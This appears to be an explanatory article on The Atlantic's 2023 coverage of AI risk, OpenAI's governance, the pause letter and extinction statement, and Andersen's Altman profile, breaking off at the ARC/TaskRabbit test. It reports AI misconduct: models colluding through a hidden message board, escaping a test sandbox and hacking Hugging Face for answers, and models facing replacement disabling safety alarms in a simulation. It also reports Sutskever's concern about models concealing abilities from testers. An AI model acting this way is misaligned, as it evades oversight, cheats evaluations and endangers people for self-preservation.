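# The Atlantic on AI risk in 2023: the warnings, the Altman profile and the OpenAI board crisis

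## Background: the magazine, OpenAI and the two public warnings of 2023

In 2023 The Atlantic, an American general-interest magazine, published articles about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Several were essays doubting that AI threatens human extinction. One was a long profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another was an early inside account of how OpenAI's board fired him that November. Readers need some background to follow these articles, covering OpenAI's unusual legal form and two public warnings that scientists and executives issued in spring 2023.

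### The Atlantic and its writers

The Atlantic, published since 1857, covers politics, culture, science and technology for general readers. By the spring of 2024 it had more than a million subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), a reprint of the magazine's own announcement. It had also won the top prize at the National Magazine Awards three years in a row.

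Ross Andersen, a staff writer, wrote the Altman profile. Karen Hao, who had already profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in 2020, wrote the account of Altman's firing with Charlie Warzel, who covers technology and media. Matteo Wong wrote about AI regularly, Annie Lowrey wrote about it from a background in economics, and Damon Beres edited and wrote technology coverage.

On 29 May 2024, after its 2023 coverage, The Atlantic announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that OpenAI may train its models on the magazine's archive and use current articles in ChatGPT's answers, with a citation and a link. Neither side disclosed the price. The same day, Beres called OpenAI's conduct "erratic" and ethically questionable in The Atlantic's *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI*. The staff union complained in NewsGuild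 of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024) that employees had learned of the agreement largely from outside sources.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three terms

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes replies to users' typed questions and requests, on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what is likely to come next in a passage. The model composes a reply by repeating that prediction. OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, on 14 March 2023, and paying customers could use it in ChatGPT.

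Earlier AI systems had impressed specialists, but anyone could try ChatGPT. The first public worries were about everyday matters. DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) mentioned widespread fear of cheating in schools and universities. Investment came quickly too, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, dates a Silicon Valley race to build and sell AI from ChatGPT's debut. The subject was unusual for a general magazine because some of the people running this race also said publicly that the technology might end very badly for everyone.

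Those warnings concern systems more capable than ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and makes it the company's goal. Superintelligence means AI decisively more capable than any human.

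Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend. It bears on existential risk because people might lose control of a misaligned AI. *Amoral Drift* describes two ways this could happen, neither of which requires malice. A superintelligent system might pursue the goal people gave it while ignoring everything else they value, as in the well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips converts much of the universe into them. Or it might develop goals of its own that leave no room for human wellbeing.

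### OpenAI's structure before November 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported that donors had committed $1 billion. Donors gave far less, $130.5 million according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed a later restructuring.

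A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their legal duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's leaders stated that purpose very broadly in its Charter, writing, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. They also promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. But they also argued that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turned out, so the organisation was committed both to racing and to recognising when to stop. *Amoral Drift* notes that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce the directors' duties at a nonprofit of this kind, so members of the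 public generally cannot.

To stay at the cutting edge, OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a commercial arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. The company could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, but it capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

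The nonprofit's board governed the nonprofit directly and, through it, controlled the company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement OpenAI published in early 2023, explained the cap as a way to remove the temptation to seek unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It added that the nonprofit could override any commercial interest and even cancel the company's obligations to its equity holders.

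Altman made the same case to the US Senate in May 2023, in testimony that *Not for Private Gain* quotes at length. He told senators that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that a majority of the board was independent. If independent means coming from outside the company, the second point was no longer true by November. Outsiders had held five of the eight seats in 2019, but according to the list Gizmodo published, the board now had three insiders (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University). The outsiders therefore needed at least one insider to form a majority.

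Microsoft supplied most of the money. It invested in 2019, in 2021 and again in January 2023, when OpenAI (2023) disclosed only a "multi-billion dollar investment". GeekWire's *Microsoft’s new multibillion-dollar OpenAI investment comes with new level of secrecy* cited Bloomberg's figure of $10 billion over several years. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Microsoft started with $1 billion and its total passed $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of profits up to 100 times its initial investment. The cap on the first $1 billion alone was therefore $100 billion. It would limit Microsoft's returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which is roughly what its founders thought AGI would make it.

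Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting it, as Confino (2023) explained in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Microsoft's contract also gave it no right to AGI, and Gizmodo noted that the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Once the board decided it had, the most valuable technology OpenAI could make would fall outside Microsoft's licence.

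The directors had nearly complete power on paper, but the company they governed depended on Microsoft, whose cloud service, Azure, was the exclusive provider for all of OpenAI's computing. *Amoral Drift* emphasises this dependence. It argues that OpenAI's founders guarded against pressure from shareholders but left the organisation open to pressure from everyone else with a claim on its future profits, above all Microsoft and the company's own hard-to-replace staff. The chapter dates from after the firing and draws on it, so it is partly hindsight, but OpenAI had disclosed its dependence on Azure in an announcement ten months before the board acted.

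In October 2025, OpenAI ended the capped-profit arrangement and turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit kept control and a 26% stake, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

### The pause letter

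The first of the two warnings, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days after GPT-4's release. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories would not agree to it quickly.

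The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market, so ChatGPT would have stayed online. It wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that would make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing compliance. It also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and liability for harm that AI causes.

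The institute's main reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It said AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in the model. It then asked readers four questions, about machines flooding the public with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. It said unelected technology leaders should not be the ones to answer them.

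Two of those four questions are about ordinary social harm, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The reading list at the end includes books about superintelligence as well as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Critics still objected that the institute was drawing attention away from more immediate problems such as biased algorithms.

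The institute also quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which had suggested that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit their growth in computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now."

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute now counts 31,810 signatories. Its page is dated 22 March 2023, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says he signed on 29 March.

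Altman did not sign the letter. In April he said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a six-month pause would have required less of OpenAI than the institute supposed. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, also declined to sign, arguing that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

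### The extinction statement

The second warning came on 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risk. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that hosts it, says they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. It also says that the harm AI was already doing needed attention, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks. The sentence people signed mentions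 extinction but not these more immediate harms.

This time Altman signed, as did the heads of the two laboratories closest to his, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again, and so did Gates, who had declined to sign the first letter. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Bengio for work on neural networks, also signed. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed from OpenAI, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Meta's leaders did not sign.

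An executive who had refused to sign the pause letter could accept this statement because it sets no deadline and asks nobody to stop anything. Altman could sign it and go on training models. But the signatories had now told the public, under their own names, that the technology they were selling posed a risk that belonged alongside nuclear war, and journalists could reasonably ask why they went on building it.

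## Spring to winter 2023: essays that doubted the extinction warnings

In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, Annie Lowrey interviewed Amba Kak for The Atlantic under the headline "AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky." Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society. In response to the letter, she discussed harms that AI was already causing and compared regulating AI with regulating banks. Kak is one of the present-harms critics, the researchers and advocates who think bias, surveillance, fraud and concentrated power matter more than a hypothetical catastrophe.

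Kak wrote for the magazine again on 9 November, with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute. Kak and Myers West (2023) argued in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* that the debate was often far removed from how people use AI. They thought AI already posed economic and physical threats, above all to the most vulnerable.

Matteo Wong covered these critics most fully in an essay on 2 June, three days after the extinction statement. The Atlantic published it as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", and it also circulated as *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (2023). Wong quoted five critics of the industry and two people who defended the statement. He made four independent claims: that the warning advertises the product, that it draws attention from present harms, that it invites regulation the companies can shape, and that GPT-4 was only a modest advance.

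### The warning as advertisement

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Wong that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Wong wrote that investors would take it to mean that a few executives control something as transformative as fire or nuclear fission, so it would be foolish not to invest. He also thought the warning shielded the companies from blame, because they could later say they had begged for regulation. He wrote that tobacco companies, oil magnates and Facebook had handled their own crises in much the same way.

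Wong also quoted people who took the warnings seriously. Yoshua Bengio told him that AI had become capable enough to risk a world-ending catastrophe, either by itself or in someone's hands, and that "we may have one chance, and that's it". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said the company leaders' signatures could reflect genuine concern, and Wong added that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. Even on this charitable reading, Bender asked in reply, "why are you still building it?" OpenAI's answer is the Charter's argument about staying at the cutting edge. That argument is convenient for the company, but OpenAI may still believe it sincerely.

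The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cited Wong's essay as an example of "conspiracy theories" that people raise safety concerns to distract from real problems. That is a bit harsh, since Wong accepted that some signatories were earnest. But Wong also wrote of a "regulatory charade" and a posture that "aims to inoculate" companies from criticism. Those are claims about intent, and he supports them mostly with other people's suspicions.

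Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the risk is real. That determines whether the warning deserves attention, regardless of whether the signers were all honest or some of them stand to profit.

Not every signatory believed the extinction warning. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (1 June 2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and resolved to stop signing group statements.

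Wong's first claim is stronger as a claim about effects, because it then doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, later argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the doomers' campaign mainly made the makers of generative AI far more powerful than they deserve to be. Bender has kept to her view, and Bender (2026) describes grouping chess programs, translation software and chatbots under the name "AI" as part of a marketing pitch.

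### Distraction from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, told Wong that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems regulation should solve. Wong listed some of those problems: facial recognition that misidentifies people by race and gender, biased medical diagnoses, sexist recruiting software, financial scams and nonconsensual pornography. Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow who studies algorithmic bias, said the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from areas where work could start at once. Wong suggested it might do so because present harms fall mainly on marginalised people and are easy to ignore, while the end of civilisation would hurt the privileged too.

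The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who is not opposed to the industry, took up Wong's argument within days and made it more specific. *Existential Risk?* (2023), which cites Wong, argues that regulators who spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons are not spending it on data privacy, transparency or antitrust rules, which would cost technology companies money.

All of this assumes a fixed amount of attention. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction might instead make people take AI's effects on society more seriously in general, and some of that new interest would go to bias and fraud. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and Wong offered no measurements.

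According to Häggström, Erich Grunewald examined several proxies for attention and resources after the spring of 2023 and found that work on AI's present harms had gained substantially over the rest of the year. Grunewald could not show that the extinction warnings caused the gain, because too much else was happening at the time.

The public record is mixed, but most of it supports the same conclusion. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its previous grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. However, Britain's AI Safety Summit in November devoted three of its four roundtables on risk to subjects connected with extinction, and only one to democracy, civil rights and fairness.

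Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they conducted three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines, all about existential risk, all about immediate harms or all about AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. They then rated outcomes of these kinds on some or all of three measures: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

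Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which leaned towards the critics' view but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect in the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people.

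So the claim looks wrong about the public, at least in the short run, though five headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage. The experiments also can't show whether Ng's version is right, because a senator who worries about both kinds of harm may still have time to write only one bill.

### Regulation the companies could shape

Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman told a Senate panel that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models grew more powerful. He proposed a new government agency for AI, as did Microsoft. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the European Union's AI rules were too strict. After a backlash he tweeted that the company had "no plans to leave".

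This is the best evidence in Wong's essay. Altman was asking for rules that did not exist yet while objecting to rules that legislators were writing. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* pointed out that the European proposal dealt with present concerns such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI. An executive could sincerely want oversight of much stronger systems and still think these rules were bad, but he would be opposing regulation that would soon burden him while supporting regulation that did not burden him yet.

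Wong saw a pattern of executives asking for regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation", and the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked for clear rules in early 2022, months before his arrest for fraud. Whittaker called the plan for an AI agency "warmed-up leftovers" from discussions she had joined in 2015. She expected the companies to hollow out any such agency from within, which economists call regulatory capture. Raji objected that an agency would take decades to matter.

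The critics wanted public documentation of training data, liability for harmful output, antitrust legislation and enforcement of existing law. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a nonprofit that opposes mass surveillance, argued that store staff who systematically target Black customers violate civil-rights law, and he saw no difference when an algorithm does it.

But some of the industry's critics wanted an agency too. In December, Marcus told Damon Beres in *AI's 'Fog of War'* (2023) that the United States needed a Cabinet-level AI office because Congress cannot pass a new law for every new model. He also asked for safety checks before companies deploy a model widely, audits afterwards, and involvement from independent scientists. The proposal for an agency is therefore poor evidence of an attempt at capture. It matters more who would staff the agency and whether it could block a product.

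In August 2025, Wong reported that AI company executives now described Chinese AI as a greater threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for moving faster, and that the Trump administration was telling them to do so.

### The claim that progress was only incremental

Wong wrote in June 2023 that GPT-4 and similar programs had improved "only incrementally". Whittaker told him there were no "fundamental step changes in how these systems work", just more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In December Marcus went a little further and suggested to Beres that generative AI might have reached a plateau. Google had practically unlimited money, he reasoned, yet its new Gemini model was not much better than GPT-4. But he thought other kinds of AI might still advance, and he expected people in fifteen years to look back on the technology of 2023 as he looked back on flip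 phones.

If there was a plateau, it lasted about nine months. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced a "reasoning model", trained to work for long stretches on hard problems in science, mathematics and coding. Its competitors soon had their own. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts enormous numbers of increasingly difficult tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to a correct result. This changed the method as well as the scale, so Whittaker's narrower point did not hold up either. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

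Wong (2026) reported in *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* that by August 2026 the leading models had near-superhuman hacking abilities and were contributing to serious mathematical research. OpenAI had given some internal models hard or impossible tasks in a sealed test environment. The models used a bug in an internal program to build a message board, where they left notes and divided up the work. When OpenAI rebuilt the program without the board, the models found another way to set it up. They eventually broke out of the test environment and spent days hacking into Hugging Face, which provides tools for AI developers, to look for the answers. The collusion had begun in early May and went on for months before OpenAI noticed.

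Wong was still right that the products on sale in June 2023 were not about to end civilisation. But he was mistaken to treat a small step between two models as a reason to expect little from later ones. His critics' other point, that AI "need not advance at all to hurt people", didn't depend on the forecast and is still true.

*AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Schneier's website, offers a related reassurance that has held up less well. It cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the view that people will see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. The Hugging Face episode was not an existential danger, and Brooks could fairly call it the kind of early warning he expected, but OpenAI missed it for months while it was happening on the company's own computers.

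### Other writers in the magazine

Not everyone at The Atlantic was dismissive. In March, Marcus had warned there of "a moment of immense peril" because he thought bad actors would use language models to flood the public with misinformation. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023), he gave the same reason for signing the pause letter, and he expected trouble in the 2024 election. So signing the letter did not necessarily mean fearing superintelligence. In December he compared the quarrel over short-term and long-term risks to people who work on car accidents fighting with people trying to cure cancer.

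Ross Andersen took catastrophe more seriously than any of them. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (Andersen, 2023), published on 2 May, described a war game that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed. Former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers had played it 115 times. The players learn that an enemy considering a nuclear strike may be able to cut the president off from American nuclear forces. In many games, players who feared this wanted to let algorithms decide whether to launch.

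Andersen thought the temptation would grow as the time to respond shrank. Bombers had given a president an hour or more of warning, while missiles from a nearby submarine leave fifteen minutes at most. He wanted a treaty to keep AI out of nuclear command permanently. He conceded that countries would struggle to verify compliance, but hoped the treaty would at least create a taboo.

Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, later agreed not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the agreement was easy to reach because neither leader would have considered letting AI decide. Schneider's results are a reason to doubt this, since her players included people who had held that kind of office, and some of them considered it, though only in a game.

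In October, Raji published "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future", an essay whose title states the position she had taken with Wong. Karen Hao wrote that month about fears that advanced models could acquire "unexpected and dangerous capabilities", and about American plans to control the export of such models. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the worldwide licensing regime that the Commerce Department later created for closed models (those whose inner workings the developer keeps private). The Trump administration did not enforce it, according to ChinaTalk, but introduced its own export controls on models in 2026.

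Beres wondered in December whether fear of extinction had become its own kind of hype. "My own opinions seem to shift by the day," he wrote.

### Wong's change of view in 2025

Wong's opinions shifted too. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, which the magazine published on 21 August 2025, has a subtitle describing the industry's apocalyptic voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". It opens with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who told Wong he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around.

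One reason for the change was how AI models had started to behave. In a simulation by Anthropic, models facing replacement frequently disabled the alarms in a room where an imagined executive was short of oxygen. Outside the laboratory, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler" and gone on a white-supremacist tirade. Assessments by companies and independent researchers suggested that the best chatbots were becoming more useful for building biological weapons.

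Wong also found that the two camps had moved closer together. In 2023 he had presented a choice between a future cataclysm and everyday harm. Now chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychotic episodes, and a Meta chatbot had persuaded an elderly man to travel to New York to meet "her". He fell on the way and died three days later. Wong treated such harm as both a failure of existing technology and a warning about stronger systems. Organisations that worried about extinction had begun working on privacy, deepfakes and automation. Raji, who had complained of a "sci-fi narrative" two years earlier, told him that today's shortcomings could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow".

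Neither Raji nor Wong had become a doomer. Raji still thought the idea of self-improving, conscious machines had little to do with how these systems work. Wong noted that OpenAI's new GPT-5 could not reliably count the Bs in "blueberry", and that two people who helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario ending in human extinction, had already pushed back their forecast. He took the pessimists seriously mainly because a tiny number of people were shaping a very consequential technology with hardly any public oversight, a concern Whittaker or Kak could have raised in 2023.

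Not all of his colleagues agreed with him. Around the same time, The Atlantic ran *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, which describes the effect of believing in imminent superintelligence as "psychosis-as-a-service". GPT-5's disappointing reception and talk of a financial bubble then put the pessimists on the defensive, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

A year later, after the Hugging Face hack, Wong wrote that it was "past time to start worrying". He still remarked that frightening disclosures might appeal to investors in a company about to go public. He also called the idea that groups of AI agents could effectively undermine human instructions speculation, though "far more grounded" than even six months before.

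## Summer 2023: Ross Andersen's profile of Sam Altman

In the spring of 2023, around the time of his essay on nuclear weapons, Ross Andersen was reporting a much longer article about OpenAI. The Atlantic published it online in July as *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* and in the September print issue as *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023). Andersen visited the company's San Francisco headquarters in April. In June he joined Altman in Seoul and Singapore, near the end of a world tour on which Altman met more than ten heads of state and government. Andersen interviewed Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and several OpenAI researchers and policy staff.

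Andersen came away thinking that Altman was highly intelligent and seemed sincere, but he wrote that "no single person, or single company, or cluster of companies" in one part of California should steer a technology as powerful as the one Altman described. He didn't trust OpenAI's founding charter to guide the technology either, since the charter had "already proved flexible". He wanted "a vigorous new politics", and thought most people outside the industry had not yet noticed what was happening.

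### Altman's reasons for going ahead

Altman told Andersen that he did not regret releasing ChatGPT, because releasing a weaker system early gave the public time to prepare. He said OpenAI could instead have worked in private for another five years and then produced something "jaw-dropping".

But ChatGPT alerted competitors too, which weakens this argument. Andersen reported that investors and large companies quickly moved tens of billions of dollars into similar research, which left everyone less time to prepare. OpenAI knew about this risk. In its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report on the model, OpenAI described asking expert forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months, or publicising it more quietly, would reduce the effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released GPT-4 in March.

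Altman also thought it would be foolish for Americans to slow OpenAI down. He said that governments would run a project like this in a properly functioning world, but that as things stood, people in liberal democracies should prefer OpenAI's success to that of "authoritarian governments". He and Andersen had been talking about China, and both assumed that whichever countries built AGI first would gain a serious advantage.

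Altman was blunter about employment than many people in his position. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," he told Andersen, although he had promised students in Seoul a "golden age". He expected better jobs to replace the lost ones but couldn't say what they would be. He gave teaching as his example of work that people would always want a human to do, which Andersen found hard to reconcile with Altman's enthusiasm for AI tutors.

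Altman expected so much income to move from workers to the owners of capital that only massive redistribution could correct it. One idea, which he called "probably bad", was to give everyone on Earth an equal share of the world's AI computing capacity each year, to use, sell or pool with others. OpenAI's later proposals are more conventional. Fortune (2026) reported on a 13-page company paper from that April about rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day. Mother Jones (2026) described one of its proposals, a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings.

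In Singapore, Andersen asked about the extinction statement, which Altman had signed a few weeks before. Altman said people should take the danger seriously whether the chance was 0.5% or 50%, and that he was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50". Taken literally, that could mean any chance up to about 25%. Altman's main fear was that a misaligned model would create a pathogen that spread unnoticed for weeks and then killed half the people it infected. He also worried about AI hacking into nuclear-weapons systems.

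Altman did not "see a long-term happy path" without an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not secretly making weapons. He didn't expect China to give up control of its AI, but hoped it would cooperate "in a narrow way" to avoid a catastrophe. He also told Americans to cheer on OpenAI against authoritarian states. This makes China's cooperation harder to get, but the two positions are compatible, since rival powers have signed arms treaties before.

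### Sutskever's worry about hidden abilities

Sutskever had recently moved most of his own work to alignment, which he considered the hardest technical problem ahead. He told Andersen that a sufficiently capable AI might realise that people were red-teaming it (testing it by trying to make it behave badly) and hide its abilities. It might then behave differently once it became powerful. Its makers could build something far more capable than themselves without knowing they had done so or what it intended.

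If he was right, Altman's case for gradual release is weaker than it sounds, because early models that hide their abilities are a poor guide to later ones. Sutskever proposed studying what happens inside the models, using AI to help with that research, and eventually having teams of smaller AIs permanently monitor the most powerful ones. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI reliably pursue a chosen value.

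Altman thought it might be prudent to build an AI with real agency soon, while such systems were still weak enough to study. Geoffrey Hinton agreed. "After they've taken over, it's too late to do the experiments," he told Andersen.

### Whether GPT-4 understood anything

These fears assume that language models can form some working picture of the world, which many researchers doubted. Emily Bender called GPT-4 a "stochastic parrot", a mimic that picks up superficial correlations between symbols. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that language models alone would never truly understand anything, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

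Altman thought it was a weak objection that GPT-4 only makes statistical correlations. He argued that critics who say this would have to admit that their own brains do the same. Andersen pointed out that nobody understands the brain well enough to check. But the main question is whether a program that learns only from sequences of symbols can develop an internal model of whatever produced them, and researchers can test that without understanding the brain, using a program small enough to examine.

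Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Emergent World Representations*, and Andersen made it his main evidence. They used Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so the symbols themselves did not indicate, for example, that the square C4 lies below B4.

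After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data.

They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the numbers inside the model whether each square was empty, black or white. At the model's most informative layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter for an untrained model.

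In their most persuasive test, Li and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model until the probe read one square differently, for example as holding a black disc instead of a white one, and then let the model continue. The model now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the model was using its internal board to choose moves.

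A simpler, linear probe failed badly, so one possible objection was that the more complex probe, not the model, had computed the layout of the board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this in 2023 by finding that a linear probe succeeds if it looks for "my discs" and "your discs" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found that seven different language models learned the layout of the board.

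Later work has also shown that these internal models can be fragile. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the Othello model largely follows the rules throughout a game. But it also describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. That version accepts a next move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid.

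*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 24 game-playing models. The models chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary testing, but against most of them, at least one specially designed opponent could force an illegal move almost every time.

So predicting symbols can yield more than superficial correlations, at least in Othello. The experiment is much weaker evidence about GPT-4, which learned from human writing, where there is no single board to recover. Li and colleagues left that question open, and *MetaOthello* (2026) still describes the general dispute as unsettled. Andersen was fairly careful on this point, writing that even scientists who credit GPT-4 with a rich model of the world consider that model much less robust than a person's.

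### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known episode in the profile involves the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before release. A team led by Beth Barnes wanted to know whether the model could gain resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown.

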